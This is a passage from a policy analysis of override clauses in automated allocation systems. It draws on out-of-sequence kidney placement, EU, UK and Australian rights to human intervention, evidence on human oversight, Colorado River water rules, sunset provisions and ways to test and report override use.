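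The partner kidneys are useful evidence because two kidneys from one donor are usually of similar quality. If a patient near the top of the list had just accepted one, there was little apparent reason to think the other could not be placed. In 2024, only 14.8% of the second kidneys went to the hospital that had taken the first, which seems the obvious place to try. Over the five years, the second kidneys spent a median of 24.1 hours in cold storage, compared with 19.4 for the first.

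The comparison is not quite fair to the OPOs. One kidney may have damage that the data don't show, and a hospital that takes a risk on one may not want both. The definitions also account for some of the extra hours, since the in-sequence kidney is always the one that was accepted before the OPO began skipping candidates.

Patients who received a kidney out of sequence did about as well as those who received one in sequence, but they were more likely to have private insurance (29.1% against 23.0%) and less likely to be Black (32.4% against 40.3%). Among patients who had started dialysis, those who received a kidney out of sequence had been on it for a median of 2.7 years, against 4.7 years for the others.

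Skipping the list was justified entirely by the claim that it saves kidneys, and the national figures don't support that claim. The share of recovered kidneys that nobody used reached a record 27.9% in 2023. *The Reality of Kidney Nonuse* (2025), an infographic from the OPOs' trade body, AOPO, reports that 9,266 recovered kidneys went unused in 2024 and that nonuse had risen by 83% in five years. Waste rose along with overrides, but that doesn't prove that the overrides failed. OPOs were also recovering more kidneys from donors in poorer health, and waste might have risen even faster if they had kept to the list.

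The growth is easier to explain by incentives. Federal regulators had begun to judge OPOs by how many of their organs were transplanted, and a 2021 change to the allocation system had made placement more complicated. An OPO could improve its score by skipping the list, and it faced almost none of the penalty that Lohmann attaches to an override. The skipped patients bore the loss, usually without ever hearing about the kidney.

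There were also signs of favouritism. In November 2024, members of a transplant oversight committee were concerned about how many organs had gone out of sequence to a local hospital with business ties to the chief executive of an organ procurement organisation (OPO).

### The regulator's response

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency in charge of the transplant system, raised that concern in a directive it sent on 21 February 2025. HRSA (2025) read the exception for waste very narrowly. In its view, the regulation lets a hospital that has already received an organ give it to another suitable patient if the intended one can't use it, but only if that particular organ would otherwise be wasted. A general wish to avoid waste is not enough, and the exception does not cover out-of-sequence offers by OPOs at all. If HRSA is right, OPOs had made thousands of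 placements using an override they did not have.

HRSA directed the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the allocation policies, to ban batch offers to hospitals, define what counts as an offer, and propose a way to show patients how often OPOs pass them over. HRSA also let the network resume exploring trials of faster placement, provided it published the protocols and results and could end trials that went badly.

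The scrutiny seems to have had an effect. Across all organs, the share allocated out of sequence fell from 19% in 2024 to 15.2% in June 2025, according to *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* (Becker's Hospital Review). In April 2026, OPTN (2026) told its board that early data showed a reduction since 2025.

If skipping the list had been saving many kidneys, waste should have risen after the crackdown. Instead, the share of kidneys discarded fell in 2025, according to the Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026), a campaign group. The crackdown may not have caused the fall, because donations from deceased people also fell that year. If the kidneys no longer being donated were mostly poor ones, the discard rate would have dropped anyway. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that the system faced several pressures, including a Senate investigation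 into patient safety and a federal decision to decertify an organ group in Miami.

Few people involved want to ban exceptions entirely. *Fixing a Mismatch* argues that proper out-of-sequence placement saves usable kidneys, and suggests changing the list so that older kidneys go first to older patients nearby. Many placements that are now overrides would then follow the rule. In January 2026 the network's board discussed letting several hospitals assess a hard-to-place kidney at the same time. The kidney would still go to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepts it.

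The network has also worked on criteria for kidneys that need a faster route, but a good trigger has been hard to find. One proposal used how long a kidney had been in cold storage when the OPO offered it. According to OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025), the network's data committee objected that the current system can't establish that time reliably, so nobody could audit the rule. By April 2026 the criteria had been outlined, but parts of the wider reform were still in development or on hold.

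A count of refusals would be easier to check. Researchers commonly call a kidney hard to place once it has gone past the hundredth place on the list. Of the kidneys allocated out of sequence in 2022 and 2023, only a third had been refused by hospitals at least 100 times. A rule allowing overrides only after 100 refusals would have ruled out about two-thirds of those overrides, including some that were justified, such as an override for a kidney with 60 refusals and only a few usable hours left.

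## Do general rights to human intervention fill the gap?

Someone who doesn't qualify for an exception under a benefit or water law may still have a more general right to a human decision. European data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, and newer laws on AI and welfare provide for human oversight. But each of these rights has its own condition, and none clearly lets a human depart from a binding formula. They help people whose data is wrong more than people who fare badly under the rule itself, and they hardly help a region that gets too little water.

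### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* that a French law of 1978 barred court decisions that assessed someone's behaviour by automated processing alone. The EU made this a general right in 1995, and it has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since 2018.

Article 22 applies only to a decision about a person that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, so most disputes about benefits are over whether the decision was based solely on automated processing.

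The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". A decision therefore still falls under Article 22 if the official approves every result without looking. But suppose two officials each approve 97 of 100 results, and one reads every file while the other just clicks. Only the second official's applicants can rely on Article 22, yet both groups get the same letter with an official's name on it. The Polish job advisers who hardly ever rejected a profile could have been working either way.

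In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a human take the final step. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would get an explanation from neither company, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA claimed it hadn't made a decision.

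The same reasoning could cover a score that one public body calculates and another follows. But the court set no percentage for "strongly", so an office whose staff reject one score in five has a better case that Article 22 does not apply to it than an office whose staff reject one in a hundred.

Article 22 also has three exceptions. A body may fully automate a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. Under the first two, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Under the third, the law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 doesn't list them. Decisions about public benefits will usually come under the third exception, so the explicit right to human intervention is weakest where governments are most likely to use a formula.

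In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22's contract exception. Philip Lee, an Irish law firm, explains that a company could then automate a contract decision even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note to the member states, presented a compromise in April that kept the prohibition and dealt with contracts in an explanatory recital.

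The member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. According to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), the European Parliament still had no position four days later and faced more than 1,000 amendments. The outcome matters more to borrowers than to people on benefits, because the dispute is mainly about contracts.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

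Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk AI system so that the people overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output, and can stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties cover only software that counts as AI. The Act defines an AI system by its ability to infer outputs from its inputs, and a recital excludes programs that only carry out rules people have written. The benefit formula in the first section and Spain's table of reservoir levels would therefore fall outside the Act. The Australian aged care algorithm would be less clear-cut if it were in Europe, because its designers derived part of it statistically from past assessments.

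The system must also be high-risk. The Act's list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. For utilities, it covers only safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The recitals give water pressure monitoring as an example. Software that divides a season's water among farms would not normally be a safety component.

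These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them for areas including critical infrastructure, according to Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules will now apply to the listed uses in benefits and utilities from 2 December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* reports that the agreement also set new dates for a duty to tell people when such a system has been used on them, which they need to know before they can ask a human to overrule it.

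Article 14 changes the software but not the benefit law. Even in 2028, an official with an override button, good training and a manager's permission could still be unable to pay more than that law allows. The official would be no better off than Australia's aged care assessors with their override button.

### The British test

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the United Kingdom's own copy of Article 22 with new rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. Public bodies and companies may now fully automate most significant decisions if the person affected can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, so fully automating disability benefit decisions would need explicit consent or a legal basis with a substantial public interest.

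The safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains this test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026). For involvement to be meaningful, a human must review each decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system, and have the discretion and authority to change the result. Spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Typing in the data doesn't count either, which would defeat the Australian disability agency's argument that its planning tool isn't automated because trained people conduct the interviews.

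The test is stricter than the Act's rule for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if no human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A Polish adviser with ten spare seconds and a box to tick would have had that opportunity, so the decision would not count as entirely automated under that rule.

The draft is less helpful on fixed formulas. In the ICO's view, a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, not if it just applies a rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The draft does count it as a decision when software uses profiling to determine who gets a benefit and how much. The case of the woman with the back pay falls between these two examples, because the program uses her earnings but only to do a subtraction. A court might well find that stopping someone's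 income is a decision whatever the arithmetic, but under the ICO's wording she can't be sure of having any safeguards.

If she has these rights, the ICO expects the reviewer to look at all the data and any new evidence, and to be able to change the decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards* (2026) gives a deadline of one month from her request, or three if the case is complex. This is better than section 495B of Australia's Migration Act, which has no deadline and no duty to consider a request, but three months is a long time to go without rent money.

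The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice, which Leiu (2026) expected later in the year in *Automated decision-making*. The Act also lets ministers change the test by making regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. In its draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations apply this concept inconsistently.

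### New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill passed its third reading in May 2026 and allows wider use of automated decisions on benefits. Louise Upston, the responsible minister, said that computers would handle straightforward decisions that "do not require discretion", and that the bill strengthened requirements for transparency and "appropriate human oversight" (New Zealand Government, 2026). In her statement, she promises that people can challenge decisions but doesn't describe a power for officials to replace a result that follows the rules.

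Reserving discretionary decisions for officials protects the judgement they already have. It doesn't help a person whom a rule without discretion treats badly, because the official who used to apply that rule by hand couldn't depart from it either. Parliament can also change which decisions involve discretion, as it did with Australia's penalties for job seekers.

Australia has no general right of this kind yet. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework for automated decisions in late 2024 and is still developing the legislation. If the legislation follows the drafting advice described in the first section, officials could replace a computer's decision that isn't the correct or preferable one.

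Even with that power, an official bound by a formula would have nothing better to substitute. The aged care override bill avoids this problem because it would change the aged care law itself.

### Can the overseers do the job?

Lawmakers have relied on human oversight for years without much evidence that it works. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, while others required officials to keep their discretion or to have meaningful input. Green compared these requirements with experiments on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. Oversight could then make a bad algorithm look acceptable and shift the blame to the official using it.

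He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review both. This order is sensible, but most of the experiments concerned predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, so they are weaker evidence about an official who can see that a benefit formula has left someone without food.

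The European Data Protection Supervisor reached similar conclusions in its 2025 analysis. It lists several flawed assumptions about oversight, including the belief that operators always have the power to decide. It also cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions and were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. The child protection staff described in the previous section did better with faulty scores, so this weakness isn't universal.

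EDPS proposes presuming that a system is deciding by itself when its operators rely heavily on its recommendations. Its example is Durham police in England, who began using software in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the software. Under the presumption, the police would have to treat the tool as automated and organise effective oversight. EDPS offers this as good practice, not as an interpretation of the law.

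In May 2026 it followed up with a self-assessment for EU institutions, EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Several items would have helped in the earlier cases:

- The operator's task description explicitly mentions the power to override.
- Operators can halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal.
- Each operator has a maximum workload per shift.
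- The institution records and analyses every override.

In Poland, a workload limit and protection from reprisals would have addressed the two obstacles that advisers faced most often. In Australia, a log of overrides would have captured the disagreements that the health department discouraged assessors from recording. Another item is to have two people check high-stakes decisions independently, which catches more mistakes but halves the number of cases a team can handle.

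The EDPS checklist covers whether operators may override the system, but not in which cases. An institution with a conditional clause like section 495B could therefore tick the box even if its operators could act only after a proven malfunction. The EDPS also warns that the checklist isn't a test of legal compliance and that a system that needs frequent intervention shouldn't be used until its designers have fixed it.

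### An individual benefit case

A general right to human intervention would help most when the data are wrong. Mr D, for example, lost his bridging visa because of an incomplete entry. A reviewer who had to consider new evidence and answer within a month could have helped him much sooner.

A general right to human intervention could also have helped the 964 Australians whose payments the software cancelled without anyone considering whether to use the discretion. The law already allowed a different result, so a real review would have put each case before someone with the power to decide it. But the reviewer would have had to know that the law had changed, which the department failed to notice for well over a year. Only people who asked for a review would have benefited. If one in five had asked, about 770 people would still have lost their payments without a proper decision.

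The woman with the back pay would probably get only a polite letter explaining the formula, because it binds the reviewer too.

### A region's water or electricity

Data protection rights belong to people, and the British safeguards apply only to decisions about a person that use personal data. The formula for the Tagus–Segura transfer uses reservoir levels and river flows, so no farmer in the south-east can claim that it processed their personal data. Rights of this kind would also not cover the five-minute electricity market in eastern Australia, where companies make the offers, or an American county whose unemployment rate is too low for a food benefit waiver.

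A later step may involve personal data. If software divides a month's water among named farmers and lists one of them with 40 hectares instead of 60, that farmer could use a right to human intervention to get the entry corrected, but not to increase the total amount of water for the month.

Xcel's locked thermostats in Colorado are the exception among the energy cases, because the company controlled individual homes under a contract with each customer. Under European rules, a customer with heart disease could argue that the lock was an automated decision with a significant effect on her and ask for a human to review it. On the British timetable, the company would have a month to reply, and the heatwave would be over by then.

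## Which changes in design keep an override usable?

A general right to human intervention leaves the formula in force, so most repairs have to change the allocation law, its software or the office that runs it. Which repair works depends on what blocks the override. For example, a faster decision by the minister can't help a region that never meets the threshold. Lowering the threshold could help that region, but not an applicant whose request nobody opens.

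| What blocks the override | Change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several conditions must hold at once | Let any one of them suffice | More false openings |
| The measure reacts too slowly | Use a projection or a shorter average | Forecast errors |
| The measure relies on the same assumptions as the software | Add an outside measurement | Money, and disputes when the two disagree |
| The threshold is out of date | Recalibrate it on set dates | Lobbying at each revision |
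| Nobody foresaw the case | Allow a reasoned judgement | Overuse |
| One person holds the power | Delegate it to trained staff | Less consistent decisions |
| Requests go unanswered | Set a deadline and a result for silence | Hasty refusals, or approvals that nobody examined |
| The software can't carry out the decision | Build and test a working control | Programming, and some risk of fraud |

Most of the evidence for these changes comes from clauses that failed, and failures show what to avoid better than they show what works.

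### Changes to the trigger

New rules for the Colorado River, in the American West, use several of these changes. The river supplies water to about 40 million people. Two reservoirs store its water, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, which is further downstream. Every month a computer model called the 24-Month Study projects their levels, and the federal Bureau of Reclamation follows written rules to decide how much water to release.

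The rules for 2027 and 2028 are in the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). When Lake Powell is low, the bureau must consult the seven states that share the river if any one of these conditions holds:

- Protecting a critical level in the lake would take more than 2 million acre-feet.
- The year's release would have to fall below 6 million acre-feet.
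- The model projects a level above 3,565 feet at the end of the water year.
- A state believes that the bureau is dividing the burden unfairly between Lake Powell and the reservoirs above it, and asks for consultation.

A state can make a request without measuring anything, so it can raise problems that no threshold covers. The condition can be this easy to meet because a request only opens a discussion, and the bureau may still change nothing. Drafters of other clauses could also set an easy condition for requiring an official to review a case and a harder one for changing the result.

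A projection can make an override available before the harm occurs, whereas the 12-month unemployment average described earlier took nine months to react. But projections made in August depend on snow that hasn't fallen yet. If the August projection for Lake Powell is too low, the bureau announces only that the year's release will be between 6 and 7 million acre-feet. It adjusts the monthly releases through the winter and chooses the total in April, so water users downstream don't know the exact amount until halfway through the water year.

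Forecast errors also make it risky to set a threshold right where the harm begins. The turbines at Lake Powell's dam stop working below 3,490 feet, so the Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) requires consultation when the model projects a level below 3,500. At Lake Mead the margin is 50 feet instead of 10, because the bureau must deliver water orders it has already approved and can't cut releases as quickly. Similarly, if a benefits office needs six weeks to act on a hardship request, a trigger set for the day the money runs out comes six weeks too late.

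An outside measurement helps when the software and the trigger share a mistake. For example, ground stations detected the 2021 droughts that African Risk Capacity's satellite data missed. The clause should specify in advance which source prevails or, better, that either is enough to trigger the override, because officials will lose time if they have to settle that during a drought.

Thresholds also go out of date. Suppose a hardship clause covers people with incomes below $20,000 and prices rise by 3% a year. After ten years, $20,000 buys what about $14,900 bought at the start, so fewer poor people qualify even though nobody has changed the law. Indexing the threshold to prices easily fixes this. But indexing doesn't help with other changes, such as Malawi's farmers switching to faster-maturing maize, so someone also has to compare the trigger with actual harm periodically.

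Some cases will not meet any threshold, so the Colorado rules allow temporary departures in "extraordinary circumstances", which include dam safety, public health, other emergencies and unforeseen operating problems. A departure must go no further than necessary and sets no precedent. This exception mainly protects the dams and the river system, so a city that merely received a bad share would have trouble relying on it.

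For benefits, a ground for override based on Meehl's broken-leg example would be more useful. An official could depart from the formula by naming in writing a fact that it leaves out, provided someone else can check the fact and it makes the result clearly wrong. The woman with the back pay would meet this test. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's recommendation for aged care is broader and would let a delegate act whenever a result was clinically inappropriate.

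Overrides can be overused, as the growth of exceptions for donated kidneys showed. Requiring a checkable fact for each override would not stop all misuse, but an auditor could then verify that fact.

### Changes to the procedure

The simplest way to relieve a bottleneck is to delegate the power to override. If 300 requests arrive each month and one person can read 30, ten trained officers can read them all. Brennan and colleagues want officers in Australia's disability scheme to be able to replace a computer's decision themselves, with the chief executive as a last resort. They would rule out replacements less accurate than the original and require a clear justification for replacing a favourable decision with a harmful one.

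They also argue that faults affecting many people are more likely to go unnoticed if only the chief executive can act. An officer who corrects the same mistake 20 times in a month has good reason to suspect the program. This prediction is based on the wording of a bill, not on observation of how the power works.

Officers will not always make the same decision. The EDPS suggests in its checklist that institutions record how often people overseeing the same system disagree, and that they adopt a formal way to break ties. An office could give two officers the same 50 files each quarter and discuss the ones they decided differently. This takes some time but doesn't delay any applicant.

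A duty to decide should come with a deadline and a rule for what happens if no decision is made by then. Treating a missed deadline as a refusal is easy to implement and lets the applicant go to a reviewer, as the new 90-day rule for plan reassessments in the disability scheme does. But this helps little if the reviewer takes months or cannot depart from the formula. Treating a missed deadline as an approval protects the applicant better but puts the risk on everyone else.

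Spanish administrative law sensibly treats an authority's silence on a citizen's application as approval in general, but as refusal where approval would transfer rights over public property or a public service, or permit activities that could harm the environment. Silence on a request for extra water from a public reservoir would usually count as refusal, because giving one farmer more leaves less for others. A family's emergency payment is easier to approve by default, particularly if the amount is small and the office can stop it later.

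The outcome that applies if nobody acts also affects how people bargain beforehand. Under the new Colorado River rules, Arizona, California and Nevada must together take 1.25 million acre-feet less a year. If they don't sign an agreement on how to share the cut, the Secretary of the Interior will divide it under existing law, which requires Arizona and Nevada to take cuts before California (Water Education Foundation, 2020). Under the proposed agreement, California would give up 440,000 acre-feet a year. Arizona therefore probably has more to lose than California if the talks fail.

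Finally, the official needs a control that works. A payment program should have a field where the official can enter an amount the formula didn't produce, and it should keep that amount when it next recalculates. Rejecting the formula's result should take no longer than accepting it, unlike in Poland. A second officer could approve large payments to limit fraud. The EDPS advises institutions to reassess their oversight whenever they update the system, because a change in its logic can make the staff's training obsolete.

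### The reservoir clause, redrafted

The imaginary reservoir clause described earlier let the minister replace the shares only if storage was low and the software had raised an error flag. The override was available in 1 of the 10 years that needed it. A better version could read like this:

*The manager of the reservoir may request new shares if storage is below 30% of capacity or if the software has raised an error flag before planting begins. The minister or a trained deputy must approve or refuse the request within 48 hours, with reasons. If neither answers, the requested shares take effect after 48 hours and remain in effect until one of them decides.*

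The manager files the request because the manager has no share of the water. If each irrigation district could file its own, two unanswered requests might take effect at once and allocate the same water to both districts.

In the earlier figures, storage was low or the flag was up in 7 of the 10 bad years. Suppose that in one of those 7 the flag appeared only after planting, leaving 6 that qualify, and that the manager files in time in 5 of the 6. In the sixth, the calculations take so long that the farmers have already planted by the time the manager files, so a quick answer can't help.

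| | Original clause | New trigger only | New procedure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger factor | 2 in 10 | 6 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 6 in 10 |
| Response factor | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 5 in 6 | 5 in 6 |
| Availability | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 | about 1.7 in 10 | 5 in 10 |

These are assumed numbers, and a real reservoir could gain much less.

False openings will rise too. Under the original clause, the override opened in only 1 of the 30 good years, but under the new one it would open in up to 12. Each opening would also be riskier than before, because a request now changes the shares unless the minister refuses it. If the manager filed a mistaken request in 4 of those 12 years and the minister overlooked one of them, the farmers would get worse shares that nobody had approved. A minister who trusts the formula can prevent this by refusing within two days, which is reasonable to ask once a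 year. But the rule would be a bad one for an office with hundreds of requests a month, where a backlog would result in hundreds of unexamined approvals.

The redraft still misses 4 of the 10 bad years. A reading from the town's wells would catch the year the wells failed. The other three would need either a ground for override based on reasoned judgement or a review of what went wrong.

### Mandatory review

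A mandatory review takes place on a set date, whether or not the trigger for an override has been met. This is useful because the fault that makes an override necessary can also prevent the trigger from being met. For example, if neither the formula nor the trigger takes account of wells, a well can run dry without changing the shares or giving the minister power to change them, but the review will still take place.

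A review comes too late for most of the people already hurt by a bad result, but it can limit how many more are hurt. Suppose a fault appears at a random time and gives 100 people a month a bad result until a review finds it. With reviews every ten years, the fault lasts five years on average and affects 6,000 people, while with reviews every two years, it lasts one year and affects 1,200. But the office then has to pay for five times as many reviews, and a hurried review is more likely to miss the fault.

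The reviewer should start with a random sample of ordinary results, because requests and complaints are not representative. Brennan and colleagues cite an Australian audit of the system that calculates age pensions. The audit estimated $1.33 billion in underpayments and $3.67 billion in overpayments over three years. Pensioners who receive too much have little reason to complain, so a review of complaints would probably miss most of the overpayments. Some of these errors may come from old or incomplete data rather than the program, but a sample would reveal them either way.

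The reviewer should examine refused and abandoned requests separately. Suppose 100 people start a request, 40 give up halfway, and officials grant 30 and refuse 30. The office can report that it grants half of the requests it decides, although only 30 of the 100 people got help. The reviewer should reopen some of the 30 refusals and telephone some of the 40 people who gave up. If most of the people telephoned say they could not get a doctor's letter in time, the office should look at its procedure before changing the trigger.

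Required reviews have a mixed record of happening on time. The US Army Corps of Engineers could not always show that it had reviewed its reservoir manuals every ten years, and Spain's revision of the Tagus–Segura formula has missed its deadline by more than two years. By contrast, the Colorado River's previous guidelines, from 2007, required a formal review to begin by the end of 2020, and the Bureau of Reclamation published one that December.

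The Water Education Foundation's *Milestone Colorado River Management Plan Mostly Worked Amid Epic Drought, Review Finds* reports that the bureau concluded the guidelines had mostly worked. The bureau also stressed the need to listen to Native American tribes, whom planners had largely overlooked in 2007 although ten of them held rights or claims to about 2.8 million acre-feet a year. The Department of the Interior cites the review as one of the steps that led it to start work on new rules.

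But from 2021 the department had to take extraordinary measures to keep the dam at Lake Powell working. The review wasn't necessarily wrong, because guidelines that work for 13 years can be too weak for the next five. Still, the bureau was judging rules it had administered itself, and an outside reviewer might have looked harder at what would happen if the drought continued.

In 2007, the Government Accountability Office looked at how nine federal agencies reviewed their existing regulations. The agencies reported that reviews required by law usually led to no change, and that reviews they had chosen to do led to further action more often. This is partly because agencies choose to review rules they already suspect have problems. The difference still suggests that a required review date should come with a duty to publish the sample, the findings and a reply to each recommendation.

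### Which part should expire?

A sunset rule goes further than a review because a provision lapses unless lawmakers renew it. The effect depends on which provision lapses. If the automated rule expires, lawmakers have to defend it again, but if only the override expires, people remain bound by the formula without that safeguard.

American food benefits come close to the second arrangement. Waivers of the three-month time limit typically last one year, while the limit itself has no end date. It makes sense for an individual waiver to expire, since a town's job market may recover, but the power to grant waivers should last as long as the time limit does.

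Letting the rule expire can also do harm if nothing replaces it. If Australia's aged care algorithm lapsed overnight, deciding 390,000 packages by hand, at an hour each, would take about 230 officials a full year. A sunset rule should therefore include interim arrangements, such as continuing existing packages while officials decide new cases with the algorithm's result as advice only.

Texas has long used sunset rules for whole agencies, though not for formulas. Since 1977, most state agencies have had an expiry date, usually 12 years away, and a commission made up mostly of legislators reviews each agency before its date. The legislature has abolished several dozen agencies and merged others, but it has renewed the great majority.

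Routine renewal may mean that most agencies are useful, and Texas legislators often change how an agency works when they renew it. The expiry date gives them a bill that they have to pass, whereas they can ignore a report. But they can also fight over the bill. In 2019 the two houses disagreed about moving the state plumbing board's work to another agency, and the session ended without a renewal, though hardly anyone had wanted Texas to stop licensing plumbers. The governor kept the board going with disaster powers dating from Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

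### What the Colorado River's expiry date achieved

The Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2007), issued in the eighth year of a drought, tied water cuts to the level of Lake Mead. Arizona and Nevada took a first cut if the lake fell to 1,075 feet above sea level, and larger ones at 1,050 and 1,025. Each August, a computer model projected the lake's level for the following 1 January, and the guidelines set the cut based on that projection. The Secretary of the Interior then made the formal decision.

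The projection allowed cuts to begin before the lake reached the threshold, but the cuts were small. The largest under the 2007 tiers was 500,000 acre-feet, about 7% of the 7.5 million that Arizona, California and Nevada normally share. The states added cuts in 2019, and the government changed the rules again in 2024. By August 2026, Lake Powell and Lake Mead together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since Lake Powell began filling in 1963.

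The guidelines covered operations through 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Operating under the 2007 Interim Guidelines* gives their end date as 31 December 2025, but that period included preparing the plan for 2026. Because the guidelines were expiring, the government had to decide what would come next. According to the Bureau's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*, the formal process began in June 2023 and the department adopted new rules on 21 August 2026, 41 days before they took effect.

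The date did not force the states to agree. KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026) reported that they missed a federal deadline in February 2026. KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026) reported that Arizona, California and Nevada offered new cuts. The upstream states, Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming, offered none because they already use less water in years with little snow and still have to send a fixed amount downstream.

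The date put so little pressure on the states partly because, without new rules, the three downstream states would have lost less than half as much water as they will now, at least until the reservoirs ran too low. The department's analysis assumes a return to yearly decisions, with 8.23 million acre-feet normally leaving Lake Powell and cuts of at most 600,000 acre-feet below it, including an assumed share for Mexico. In the first year, a lapse was therefore a bigger threat to the department, which has to keep the dams working, than to the states' supplies.

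The Secretary's own powers did not expire with the guidelines, so the department could write new rules without the states and can still act in an emergency. A sunset rule should preserve this arrangement.

Under the replacement, a framework sets outer limits until 2036, such as a maximum cut of 3 million acre-feet a year for the downstream states (40% of their normal supply). Within those limits, the department expects to issue new guidelines every two years. The first set drops the tiers and fixes the cut at 1.25 million acre-feet (17%) in both 2027 and 2028. If the model projects that Lake Mead will fall below 1,010 feet, the Secretary must consult the states about doing more.

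Each set of guidelines comes with a timetable for its successor:

| Second year of each set | Step |
|---|---|
| October | Review the current guidelines |
| March | Publish a draft of the next set |
| 1 May | Deadline for proposals that the states agree on |
| 1 August | Issue the next set |

The first review must begin by 1 October 2027, after only one winter under the new rules. A single wet or dry winter could easily mislead the reviewers. Cities and farmers also have to plan for longer than two years, and Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, has said he would prefer a longer plan, according to KSL's *Feds establish goal for Lake Powell elevations with finalized 2-year plan*. The framework allows one if the states agree.

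Frequent renewal may also lead to frequent litigation, since each set of guidelines is a new decision that somebody can challenge. Nevada sued three days after the first set. It wants the court to block and cancel the plan, partly because the department allegedly failed to consider enough alternatives (National Law Review, *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*, 2026). Arizona asked to join the case in October. A water lawyer told KJZZ that the suit does not seek an immediate pause (*Arizona moves to join Colorado River lawsuit alongside Nevada*, 2026). The government's response is due by 10 December (Cowboy State Daily, *AG*, 2026), and Arizona's cuts start on 1 January 2027 (ABC15, *Arizona joins lawsuit over Colorado River water cuts*).

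### Testing the override and publishing its use

Agencies can test an override before anyone needs it, most cheaply by replaying past cases. Reviewers first judge a sample of old cases, as described in the first section. They then apply the existing and proposed clauses to every case in the sample and count the missed triggers and false openings under each.

The drafters should test a clause on cases they didn't use to write it. With 40 years of reservoir records, they could use 20 years to choose the thresholds and the other 20 to test them. Testing on past records still can't show how people will behave under the new clause. Farmers may plant crops that need more water once they know the minister can raise their share.

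To rehearse the procedure, an official enters a fictitious case that meets the trigger, and a colleague times every step until a payment or a new share appears in a test copy of the system. A rehearsal in April 2022 could have exposed the fault in Australia's penalties for job seekers. An official who tried to spare someone without a reasonable excuse would have found that the software cancelled the payment without first prompting the official for a decision.

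Staff need practice too, because somebody who uses an override once in five years will be slow at it. EDPS recommends exercises based on known failures. It also suggests regularly inserting artificial errors into the system, where they can't affect anyone, and measuring how quickly and accurately operators respond. Inserted errors have the same weakness as error flags, since testers can only insert mistakes they have thought of, so old cases that caught everyone by surprise make better exercises.

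The agency should then publish how people use the real override. The figures have to include unanswered requests, or they will flatter the office. Suppose it receives 200 requests, decides 120 within its 14-day deadline, decides 40 late and never answers the other 40. If the 160 decisions took 12 days on average, the office can truthfully report an average below its deadline, although 80 of the 200 applicants had no answer in time. A fairer set of figures would be:

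| Published figure | In this example |
|---|---|
| Requests received | 200 |
| Decided within 14 days | 120 (60%) |
| Decided late | 40 (20%) |
| Unanswered | 40 (20%) |
| Results changed | 50 (25%) |

The report should also break down the refusals by reason. If officials refused 70 of the 110 because the trigger did not hold, the reviewer can check those 70 cases for missed triggers. If they refused most of the 110 after considering the result itself, loosening the trigger would achieve little.

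Publication can cause two problems. In a small town, a table of hardship cases can identify a family, so the agency may have to combine areas or years. An office under pressure to meet its deadline may also refuse difficult cases on the last day. An outside auditor can check for this by rereading a random sample of refusals, including some from the first week and the day before the deadline.
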